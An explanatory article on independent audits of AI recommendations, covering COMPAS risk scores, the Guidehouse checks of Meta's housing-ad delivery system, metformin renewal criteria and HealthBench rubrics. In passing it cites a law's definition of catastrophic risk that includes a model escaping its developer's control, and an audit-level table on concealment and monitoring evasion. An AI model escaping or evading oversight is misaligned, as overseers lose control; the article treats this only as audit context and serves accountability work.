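# Periodic independent audits of AI recommendations in high-stakes settings

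## What an output audit is and what it can show

Organisations now use AI systems to make the same kind of recommendation thousands of times, such as whether to renew a prescription, reject an applicant or deny a claim. An output audit is a periodic, independent check of whether the recommendations such a system gave meet a written standard. Several other kinds of check are also called "AI audits", but most of them cannot show whether a given recommendation was sound.

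*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses COMPAS to show how hard it is to check a system once it is in use. Criminal courts in the United States have used COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A tool like this scores one defendant after another. Somebody probably checked the first few scores carefully, but it is hard for an outsider to know whether the thousandth is as sound as the first.

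To check whether a tool scores defendants' risk correctly, an outsider needs a set of real scores and an agreed definition of a proper score, and has to compare the two again later. One defendant's later behavior can't show whether that person's score was right. If "high risk" means a 60% chance of reoffending, then four in ten people with that label will not reoffend even when the tool works as designed. Asking the vendor doesn't help much either, since the vendor has an interest in the answer.

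### The four parts of the definition

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against predefined standards. An output audit is an audit whose main evidence is the system's recommendations.

An output audit has to examine the recommendations that real people received, together with the information the system had at the time. Rerunning the model on a clean copy is a poor substitute, because the copy may differ from the system in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, lists what can change while the underlying model stays the same: its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the databases it consults, and the rules that send a request to one model or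 another. Logged recommendations reflect all of these. However, somebody has to separate the relevant records from the rest, and Vadlamani and colleagues warn that large-scale automated filtering introduces errors of its own.

The written standard may be a law, a clinical guideline, a contract or a company policy. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, cites a commenter who argues that AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question because auditors might be liable for false assurance. Where no agreed standard exists, NTIA expects auditors to weigh many factors and wants them to disclose their scope and method so that readers can interpret the result. The auditor has to be independent because organisations may judge themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would. Audits also have to be repeated, because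 a result from March is weaker evidence about the system's recommendations in September.

Suppose a state commissions an output audit of the risk scores used in its courts. The *auditee*, the organisation under audit, is the court system, which uses the scoring tool but did not build it. State policy requires scores to rest on the defendant's true record. The auditor turns this policy into a *criterion*, a requirement that each score either meets or fails. Here, the number of earlier arrests entered into the tool must equal the number in the court file. The *audit period*, the time under examination, runs from January to March. The *sampling frame* is the complete list of scores from those months, say 9,000 scores. The auditor draws a sample from this list, probably treating the "high risk" scores as a separate group, or *stratum*, because a mistake there can keep someone in jail.

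*Reviewers*, people qualified to read court files, then check the sampled scores against the criterion. An AI model, called a *judge model*, may do some of the grading. When two reviewers disagree, a procedure called *adjudication* settles the case, for example by having a third reviewer decide. The auditor also reports how well the reviewers agreed, using *kappa*, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The auditor uses the sample to estimate the *error rate*, the share of all scores in the period that fail.

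Now suppose the error rate is 1% in winter and 6% in spring because one county has changed the way it records arrests. This is *drift*, a change in the system, its inputs or its setting that alters the error rate. The state may have named *triggers* in advance, which are events, such as a software update by the vendor, that start a review before the next one is due. If the county made its change in February, the state will want a *look-back*, a re-examination of past scores that the same fault may have made wrong.

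The auditor can say whether each score in the sample passed or failed, and why, but can give only the batch's estimated error rate for the other scores. If that rate is 1%, the score of a defendant outside the sample is probably correct, but nobody has checked that defendant's file.

### Four checks that are not output audits

Before release, a developer tests a system on cases with known answers. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that companies can engineer the results of such tests, and cite Volkswagen's "dieselgate" emissions scandal as an example from outside AI. An honest test still lets the developer predict an error rate for people who resemble those in the test set. But the developer cannot use it to check the score a particular defendant receives after release, because that score does not exist yet.

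The operator's own monitoring comes much closer, because the operator holds the records, can look up individual past scores and can often tell whether they were right. NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluation was more mature and robust than independent evaluation. But Verma and colleagues report that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, and that outsiders do not find such audits credible. BSA, a software trade group, told NTIA that firms would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish what they found. That argument is self-interested but probably correct, and it is a good reason to have an outside auditor as well, rather than rely on internal monitoring both to find problems and to inform outsiders.

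A company can also obtain a certificate for the way it manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) describes as the first standard of its type, contains requirements for setting up, running and continually improving an "AI management system", meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for its AI. ISO (2025) presents a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, as a way to ensure that the bodies issuing the certificates are competent and rigorous. The process requirements that ISO lists for this standard include surveillance, re-certification and special audits after the initial one, so certification recurs, as periodic output audits do. But an output audit examines the scores themselves, whereas a certifier can conclude that the operator has a sound procedure for catching wrong scores without determining whether a particular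 score was wrong.

Product certification is closer to an output audit. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2021) describes it as verifying that a product, service or process meets specified requirements, and ISO places such schemes for AI under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Everyday usage is less precise. *What boards should demand from AI*, Legara's newspaper column for company directors, uses "AI audit" for both a check of management practices against ISO/IEC 42001 and a check of whether a specific model performs within approved limits. Only the second resembles an output audit, so a director who hears that "the AI has been audited" should ask which check was done.

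Other audits examine the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits for such models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have revenues above $500 million. They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. The auditor assesses internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, chiefly to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

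The Act limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Ten thousand wrong risk scores that each harm one defendant do not fall into any of these categories.

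Brundage and colleagues propose a broader audit than the Illinois one, which on their plan would also cover ordinary failures such as false medical information. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence a reader may place in them. Accountants already use a similar grading. Legara explains that the international standard ISAE 3000 distinguishes "limited" assurance from the more demanding "reasonable" assurance.

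| Level | Duration and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; deeper system access, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
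| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; verification down to the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques unknown to the designers |

Audits at higher levels cost more. Brundage and colleagues guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, and they consider AAL-4 infeasible at present. In their sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditors reproduced the company's internal evaluations and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure. That is useful to know about a developer, but an applicant rejected by an employer's system would learn nothing from it about the rejection.

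The idea of grading confidence carries over to output audits. An auditor who accepts the auditee's own list of recommendations is taking the auditee's word for what exists, much as an AAL-1 auditor does. One of the paper's warnings also carries over. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because an auditor can be right about the safest system and miss a riskier one beside it. This is a fair objection to treating an output audit as a verdict on a company. It also applies within a single audit. If a court runs two versions of a scoring tool and the sampling frame covers only one, a clean result will be misleading.

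### Why one pass is not enough

Suppliers keep changing their systems, and Brundage and colleagues think a finding about a frontier developer can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose stating the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and its configuration, and letting the finding expire when those conditions no longer hold. This is less of a problem for a court that keeps the same simple scoring formula for years.

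A tool's error rate can change without any change to its software if the mix of people it scores changes. Suppose a risk tool gets 1% of scores wrong for defendants whose whole record is local, and 10% wrong for defendants with records from another state. If 5% of defendants are in the second group, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1.5%. If that group grows to 30% of defendants, the overall error rate more than doubles, to 3.7%.

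Users change as well. Vadlamani and colleagues say that auditors of human-AI interaction should look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, but that no good benchmarks for it exist. An audit of outputs alone can't detect this bias. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scores are wrong and judges at first notice half of them, so 10 wrong scores influence decisions. Two years later, the judges trust the tool and notice only two of the 20, so 18 influence decisions. The error rate is 2% both times, so an auditor who looks only at scores will report no change, even though nearly twice as many wrong scores now influence decisions. To see the difference, the auditor would also need the judges' final decisions.

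### Three claims that an audit might support

People who cite a good audit result may mean that the outputs met the criteria, that the criteria were right, or that the system left people better off. An output audit directly supports only the first of these claims, and only to the extent that the sample and the reviewers were sound.

The dispute over COMPAS shows how much the first two claims can differ. Vadlamani and colleagues recount that the news organisation ProPublica cited racial disparities in false positives (high-risk predictions about people who did not reoffend) as evidence that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores met a different test of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Researchers later ran an auditing tool called AVOIR on the case and could validate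 either side's claim, depending on which definition of fairness they specified.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 400 in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low risk. The label therefore means the same in both groups, and the tool passes on calibration. To match the number of reoffenders in each group, the tool must label 500 people high risk in group A and 250 in group B. Among people who don't reoffend, it then labels 200 of 600 (33%) high risk in group A, but only 100 of 700 (14%) in group B. An auditor using the developer's criterion would pass this tool and one using ProPublica's would fail it, without either making a mistake. Auditors can't settle which criterion should govern by collecting a larger sample, because the answer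 depends on what courts owe to defendants.

An output audit does not show whether people are better off. Every score could meet every criterion while judges, nervous about the words "high risk", detain people they would otherwise have released. A score could also fail because the arrest count is off by one, but have no effect because the judge ignored it. NTIA reasonably wants auditors to ask whether a system is fit for purpose in its actual setting, but they cannot tell from a list of scores marked pass or fail. Someone would have to find out whom the judges detained and what happened to those people, then compare them with similar defendants whose judges never saw a score.

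## A complete example: the four-monthly checks on Meta's housing advertisements

In January 2023, Meta agreed with the US government to keep the delivery of its housing advertisements within set limits by sex and race. A consulting firm, Guidehouse, had to check every four months whether Meta had complied. The targets and the results from January 2023 to August 2024 are public, and outside researchers have run their own tests.

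When an advertiser pays for an ad for a flat, Meta's software chooses which users of Facebook, Instagram or Messenger will see it. That choice is the recommendation in this example. Each display of the ad to a user is called an *impression*.

### The complaint and the settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Meta, then called Facebook, in August 2018 and charged it with discrimination in March 2019. Meta chose to have a federal court decide the charge, and the Justice Department sued in June 2022. According to the department's summary of the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged that Meta's algorithms for choosing who received housing ads relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex. On this account, Meta's software could show an ad mostly to white users even if the landlord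 had aimed it at a whole city.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. It also stopped letting housing advertisers use a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and promised to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to even out ad delivery. The agreement set no numerical targets and would have lapsed at the end of 2022 if the two sides had not agreed on any. After a short extension, they agreed on targets in January 2023, which kept the agreement in force until June 27, 2026.

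The settlement and the later agreement on targets are the written standard for this audit. Meta is the company being audited, and each audit period lasts four months.

### How the system measures and adjusts delivery

The calculation starts with the *eligible audience*: every user who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. Each user counts once for every ad they saw in that time. The *actual audience* is the eligible users who saw the housing ad at least once.

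Meta takes a user's sex from his or her profile. It holds no record of race, so it estimates race or ethnicity from surname and ZIP code, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It then compares each group's share of the eligible audience's impressions with its share of the housing ad's impressions. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for the gap, which Meta calls "variance" although it is not the variance of statistics textbooks:

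variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Take an invented ad for a two-bedroom flat, with 2,000 impressions:

| Group | Share of eligible impressions | Share of the ad's impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56% | 64% | 8 points |
| African American | 14% | 9% | 5 points |
| Hispanic | 18% | 16% | 2 points |
| Other | 12% | 11% | 1 point |

The differences add up to 16 points, and half of that is 8%. The calculation halves the sum because it counts every misplaced impression twice, as an excess in one group and a shortfall in another. So 160 of the 2,000 impressions would have had to go to people in other groups for the shares to match. If women make up 55% of the eligible impressions and 58% of the delivered ones, the variance by sex is 3%.

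Meta measures variance repeatedly while an ad is running and uses the result to adjust the ad's chances of being shown. Whenever there is space to show a user an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction. Each ad's score is the advertiser's bid times the estimated probability that the user will act on the ad, plus a quality rating. The VRS changes the score by multiplying the bid. Suppose the flat's ad has a bid of 10, a probability of 0.02 and a quality rating of 0.05. It scores 0.25 and loses to a rival with 0.30. If the VRS raises the bid by half, the score becomes 0.35 and the ad wins. To choose between raising and lowering the bid, a module predicts which would reduce the variance, using the latest variance figure and a numerical summary of the user. It does not receive the user's sex or race.

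### The targets

Compliance depends on *coverage*, the share of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold. In a joint letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets that rose in three steps and then stayed at the December 2023 level. The last column of the table shows the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's fifth *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* report (2024).

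| Ads and threshold | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | By December 31, 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, variance ≤10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance ≤5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race/ethnicity, ≤10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race/ethnicity, ≤5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
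| **More than 1,000 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, variance ≤10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance ≤5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race/ethnicity, ≤10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race/ethnicity, ≤5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The invented ad has 2,000 impressions, so it counts in both halves of the table. Its variance is within both thresholds for sex, but only the 10% one for race. The targets apply to the whole batch of ads, so this does not put Meta in breach. If Meta ran 1,000 housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions each, 190 of them could exceed the 10% threshold for race by any amount and Meta could still comply.

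### What Guidehouse checked, and what it accepted

Meta proposed Guidehouse, the Justice Department consented, and Meta pays the firm. For the period ending August 31, 2024, Meta delivered its compliance report on September 30 and Guidehouse published its verification on October 30. For every housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Guidehouse received a coded identifier, the eligible and delivered impressions for each group, and Meta's own variance figure. It recalculated each ad's variance and the coverage of the batch, then compared the results with Meta's figures and the targets.

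Guidehouse confirmed compliance in all five reports it issued in 2023 and 2024, and its coverage figures differed from Meta's by 0.0% each time. Guidehouse applied the same formula as Meta to totals that Meta had supplied, so it would have caught an arithmetic mistake or a misreported result, but not an error in the totals themselves.

Guidehouse had no records of individual users, so it could not recalculate the totals. Instead, it made up user records, ran them through its own version of the calculation, had Meta run them through the real one, and compared the outputs. This was a useful test of Meta's method, but it couldn't show whether Meta had counted real people's impressions correctly.

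Guidehouse could not change some features of the measurement. One was the random noise that Meta adds to its totals for each estimated race so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them (a technique called differential privacy). The first report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), shows how much this noise can affect the results. On the invented data, coverage at the 5% threshold was 54.2% without noise and averaged 32.9% over 30 runs with it. One ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although the underlying impressions never changed.

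In that test the noise made Meta's result look worse, and Meta argued that it does so on average. By the fifth report, Guidehouse had identified two situations in which noise could make the result look better: when more ads lie just above a threshold than just below it, and when many ads have few impressions. It ruled out the first by examining the distribution of Meta's real ads, and it considered Meta's handling of small counts a reasonable way to address the second.

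Guidehouse also accepted Meta's rule for estimating race, which assigns a person to a group when the estimated probability that they belong to it is above 50%. A higher threshold would make the assignments more accurate but leave more people unassigned. Guidehouse found that the share of people assigned to a group was sensitive to the threshold, and accepted 50% because it is common in research, industry and regulation.

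Meta estimates each group's share of an ad's eligible audience from a sample of users, normally 6,000. These samples overstated racial coverage when Guidehouse tested them on invented data for its second report (2023). At the 5% threshold, coverage was 43.6% in Meta's samples and 39.2% in the whole audience. That 4.4-point gap is larger than the 4.1 points by which Meta had beaten the corresponding target for its larger ads in that period. But the gap can't simply be subtracted from Meta's reported result, because the invented ads did not resemble Meta's real ones. In later tests on new data, the samples slightly understated coverage at that threshold.

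Questions about these tests led Meta to discover that its sampling tool had been returning too few users. The tool was supposed to return at least 75% of the requested number almost every time, but did so for only 89.8% of samples, according to Guidehouse's third report (2024). The report covers September to December 2023, the first period under the final targets, when Meta's narrowest margin was 1.2 points (81.3% against 80.1%, for race at the 10% threshold). Meta had data on the fault for just over five weeks of the four months, so Guidehouse extrapolated to the rest and concluded that the effect was smaller than that margin. Meta replaced the tool on January 16, 2024.

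Guidehouse treated samples of more than 385 users as large enough, because 385 users give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. That standard is lenient for this purpose, because if the estimate of women's share of the audience can be 5 points off, an ad with a true variance of 8% may well appear to be under 5%. With 4,500 users, the margin is about 1.5 points. The low threshold probably had little effect in practice, since 98.9% of the samples contained at least half of the users requested.

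Guidehouse's fourth report (2024) records that Meta's list of ads for the next period left out some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as, for example, employment or credit ads. Recalculating from the remaining ads could not have revealed the effect of this gap in the sampling frame. Guidehouse added the missing ads, recalculated and found that Meta still met every target.

If Meta had missed a target, it would have had to explain the cause and propose a remedy. After two failed periods in a row, the parties could have started a dispute procedure that might have gone to the judge. The agreement included no automatic fine.

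The latest report listed on the Justice Department's case page is the fifth, which Guidehouse updated in December 2024. Five more would have been due for the periods up to April 2026. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so it does not show what any later reviews found or whether the parties extended the agreement beyond June 27, 2026. If they did not, the court's jurisdiction and Meta's duty to run the system both ended that day.

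### Whether compliance widened access to housing ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside, as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They chose ads whose delivery was likely to be lopsided. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, and its audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by sex and between Black and white voters. Testing six ads for two characteristics (sex and race) with three separate audiences gave them 36 pairs to compare.

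The system reduced variance. Variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs with the system off. With the system on, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs, so there was little to correct.

But with the system on, the number of different people who saw an ad for a given budget fell by an average of 9.82%, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Imana and colleagues looked more closely at the hair product and found that its ad reached fewer people in both groups in four of six comparisons. They later corrected an error in the figures for men, but the correction did not change their conclusions.

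The researchers had to guess some of what Guidehouse could see. They did not know the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them from the average delivery of all the ads with the system on. This is somewhat circular, because it assumes that the system works, but the estimate (42% Black, 58% white) is probably about right, since it was very close to the make-up of the voters whom Meta had matched to real accounts (43% and 57%). The researchers also gave the two versions of each ad different audiences to stop them from bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers may have differed between the two. Small ads for golf and hair products are only a rough guide to what the system would cost a landlord, though Guidehouse received no information on costs at all.

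Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, which had no agreed targets or reviewer. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as employment or credit, 55–60% of its impressions went to Black users, compared with 43–44% when they declared it as housing and 60–65% with the system off. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the court-backed targets made a difference.

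The fall in reach is consistent with Guidehouse's findings, because the targets concern shares of impressions, not the number of people who see an ad. Imana and colleagues point out that if an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its variance by sex is zero (assuming equal eligible shares). Variance can also fall through *levelling down*. Suppose an ad would have been shown once each to 600 white and 400 Black users from an evenly split audience, and the system cuts this to 400 of each. Variance drops from 10% to zero, but no more Black users see the ad. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), by the advocacy group Upturn, makes the same objection to the targets.

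Each ad also counts equally toward coverage, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that a platform could meet an 81% coverage target while leaving the largest 19% of ads uncorrected, which would exempt 78.9% of all impressions. They do not claim that Meta does this.

There is still a reasonable case for the metric. When it announced the targets, the U.S. Department of Justice concluded that the system would substantially reduce the variances in delivery, and noted that the system would operate on all housing ads. Marketing Dive, a trade publication, reported that the department called the outcome "groundbreaking" and hoped that other platforms would follow. The metric compares delivery with the eligible audience, which separates the effect of Meta's software, which the government wanted to correct, from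 the advertiser's own targeting. Meta added the noise because it lets people analyse totals without being able to identify anyone's race. One can also argue that levelling down still cures the legal wrong, because the Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination and doesn't promise anybody more ads.

That last argument is sound but limited, because a family looking for a flat gains nothing when other people stop seeing the ad. The loss of reach also seems to have been unnecessary. When Imana and colleagues split the $20 equally between separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they reached more people in every group than with Meta's system. They don't present this as a finished solution. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, though Meta could use its own estimates to split budgets for them.

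Guidehouse verified the targets that the parties had given it. Its task did not include judging whether those targets served people looking for homes. To measure evenness in people rather than impressions, it would also have needed Meta's figures for the number of different users in each group who saw each ad. To detect levelling down, it would have needed to know how many people the same ads reached with the system switched off.

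## Turning a written standard into criteria

When Guidehouse began checking Meta's housing advertisements, the two sides had already turned a law against discrimination into percentages. Most auditors instead start with a sentence written for doctors, caseworkers or managers, and have to turn it into a test that two reviewers would apply in the same way. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) argues that a requirement has to become a specific claim, with a stated condition for accepting it, before anyone can judge the evidence. The paper is about whether AI systems keep working when conditions change, but the requirements in a drug label need the same treatment.

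### Working through a real rule

Metformin is a common drug for type 2 diabetes. In patients whose kidneys work badly, it can increase the risk of lactic acidosis, a serious and sometimes fatal condition. Doctors therefore look at the patient's eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, which comes from a blood test and details such as age and sex. A lower number is worse. The US drug regulator, FDA (2016), required manufacturers to put these recommendations on the label:

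- Do not give metformin to a patient whose eGFR is below 30, and preferably do not start it when the eGFR is between 30 and 45.
- Measure eGFR before treatment and at least once a year afterwards, and more often in patients at higher risk of kidney trouble, such as the elderly.
- If the eGFR of a patient already taking metformin falls below 45, assess the benefits and risks of continuing. If it falls below 30, stop.
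- Stop metformin at or before a scan that uses an iodine-based dye if the eGFR is between 30 and 60, and for some other patients, including those with a history of alcoholism or heart failure.

Suppose a chain of clinics uses an AI system that reads each patient's record and recommends either renewing a metformin prescription or passing the request to a doctor. The auditor first has to decide which recommendations the rule covers. A search for "metformin" could miss brands such as Janumet and Synjardy, which combine it with another drug. The auditor also has to separate renewals from new prescriptions, because a patient with an eGFR of 38 should not normally start metformin but may continue it after an assessment. The drug's label doesn't cover a patient who stopped for eight months and now wants to resume, so the auditor has to define when a request counts as a new prescription, perhaps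 after a gap of more than 90 days.

Even a precise-looking rule such as "Stop if the eGFR falls below 30" can correctly be read in two ways. Suppose a patient has a result of 28 in March and 33 in June, and the system recommends renewal in July. One reviewer passes the renewal because the latest result is above 30. Another fails it because the eGFR did fall below 30 and no doctor has decided to resume treatment. The auditor should ask a clinician which reading is safer and write the answer into the criterion, for example that any result below 30 in the past year sends the request to a doctor. Similarly, "more often" needs an interval and "the elderly" needs an age. FDA gave neither, so the auditor should publish both as an interpretation.

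Records often lack information that a criterion depends on. Suppose the auditor samples 400 renewals, of which 372 pass, 8 fail and 20 have no eGFR on record. The error rate is 2.1% (8 in 380) if the 20 are left out and 7% (28 in 400) if they are counted as failures. The 7% figure is right, because the label calls for a test at least once a year and the system renewed the drug without one. For alcoholism, however, reviewers should assume that there is no problem unless something in the notes suggests otherwise, because doctors seldom record its absence.

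The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food benefits in the United States, is a more elaborate example. Each state checks a sample of the households that receive benefits. The federal rule for these checks, eCFR's *Review of active cases*, requires a reviewer who finds no case file to reconstruct what they can from payment records. Reviewers normally also interview the household, and use banks, payroll records and similar sources to verify whatever the household's papers do not prove. If they can't find the household, they must try at least two other sources, such as the post office or the landlord, before they record the case as not completed. Poor paperwork does not count as an error if the payment was right.

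That suits a programme whose managers want to know whether households received the correct amount. It would not suit the metformin audit, because the system renewed the drug without checking the patient's kidneys, and that remains true even if a reviewer later learns from another hospital that they were fine.

The sentence about patients whose eGFR has fallen below 45 is the hardest to turn into criteria. Reviewers can look for a dated note to see whether a doctor assessed the benefits and risks, but they can't use a yes-or-no question to judge how well the doctor weighed them.

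### Severity and tolerance

Some failures matter much more than others, so the auditor grades them and the body that commissions the audit sets a limit for each grade. The limits below are invented.

| Failure | Severity | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed with a latest eGFR below 30 | Severe | 0.1% |
| Renewed with an eGFR of 30–44 and no doctor's assessment | Serious | 1% |
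| Renewed with no eGFR on record | Serious | 1% |
| Renewed on a normal eGFR more than 12 months old | Minor | 5% |
| Passed to a doctor although nothing stood in the way of renewal | Minor | 10% |

Setting these limits takes judgment about how much harm a failure does and what must be given up to avoid it. The last row is there because a system could avoid every dangerous renewal by passing every request to a doctor, which would make it useless and leave some patients waiting for a drug they need. Similarly, according to the American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), a triage tool in an emergency department may reasonably raise more false alarms in order to miss fewer critical cases.

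The auditor should report each grade of failure separately. If 3 of a clinic's 1,000 renewals fail severely and 20 fail in minor ways, the severe failures are at three times their limit, even though the combined error rate of 2.3% sounds acceptable.

SNAP reviewers measure severity in dollars. For 2014, an incorrect payment counted towards a state's error rate only if it was wrong by more than $37, and the threshold has since changed each year with the government's estimate of the cost of a basic diet. An error of $36 would not have counted, but the regulations in the eCFR still require the reviewer to report the incorrect information so that the state can act on it.

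### Checklists and expert judgement

The metformin criteria are *explicit*, meaning the auditor writes down in advance what a reviewer has to find. With *implicit* criteria, an expert reads the record and decides from their own knowledge whether the recommendation was sound.

Reviewers agree more often on precise questions. At a chiropractic teaching clinic, three auditors answered 20 objective and 41 subjective questions about patients' records. *Intra- and inter-rater reliability of an electronic health record audit* reports that different auditors gave the same answer 82% of the time on the objective questions and 70% on the subjective ones. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 and 0.44. Individual auditors also sometimes changed their answers when they answered the same questions twice, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.63.

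Both kinds of question were on a checklist, so this was not a test of unguided judgement. A more direct comparison comes from nine English hospitals, where doctors, nurses and audit staff reviewed 692 sets of case notes, both by rating the care overall and by counting how many of about 35 criteria it had met. On a scale where 1 is perfect, consistency between two reviewers from the same profession was 0.46 to 0.52 for overall ratings and 0.61 to 0.88 for criteria. Overall ratings by people from different professions hardly matched. Average scores were nevertheless similar under both methods, between 70% and 79%. An auditor who only wants to know the general quality of care could probably use either method, but criteria give better support to one who has to tell a clinic that a particular recommendation was wrong. Using criteria can also be cheaper, because the audit staff in these hospitals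 could apply them without clinical training.

Experts notice things that nobody thought to list. Suppose a patient's eGFR was 70 in March, and in her renewal request in May she mentions she has been vomiting for four days. The renewal meets every criterion, but a doctor would realise that she may be badly dehydrated, that dehydration can harm the kidneys quickly, and that the March result may be out of date. However, experts also tend to judge care more harshly when they know the patient later came to harm. If a strict reviewer and a lenient one disagree, neither can point to a requirement that settles it.

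### How physicians wrote and tested rubrics for health answers

A *rubric* is a set of criteria with points attached. The best-known rubrics for AI health answers are in HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese test, reports 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and whether the model followed instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. An auditor of metformin renewals has an easier job,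 because one carefully written set of criteria can be used for thousands of recommendations.

OpenAI also had physicians apply 34 of the more general criteria to models' answers, usually with two physicians per case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians disagreed about whether the answer met the criterion. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as a grader, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another (55–75% of the time in both comparisons).

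Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the cause of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or contained ambiguous phrasing, 13.4% when the medical question itself had no clear answer, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. An auditor who wants reviewers to agree should therefore give them the complete record. This would help only somewhat, because the uncertainty labels explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement and most of the rest remains unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure how much of the disagreement came from individual physicians being inconsistent. Three AI models classified about 70% of the criteria as calling for a value judgement. Physicians would probably agree more often on a factual criterion, such as whether an eGFR is below 30.

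The way a rubric combines its points can matter as much as the criteria do. HealthBench criteria are worth between −10 and +10 points, and *ClinConsensus* describes the scoring as compensatory, meaning that good points can offset bad ones. For example, an answer that earns 8 points for each of four useful pieces of advice and loses 10 for recommending a dangerous dose still gets 22 of a possible 32 points, which looks decent. *ClinConsensus* instead uses a score with a threshold, so strength on some criteria can't make up for falling short on others. An audit of consequential recommendations should likewise not let good points offset severe failures. Averages across conversations can also mislead. The 2025 survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third and that models remain unreliable in emergencies, even though average scores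 had doubled within a year.

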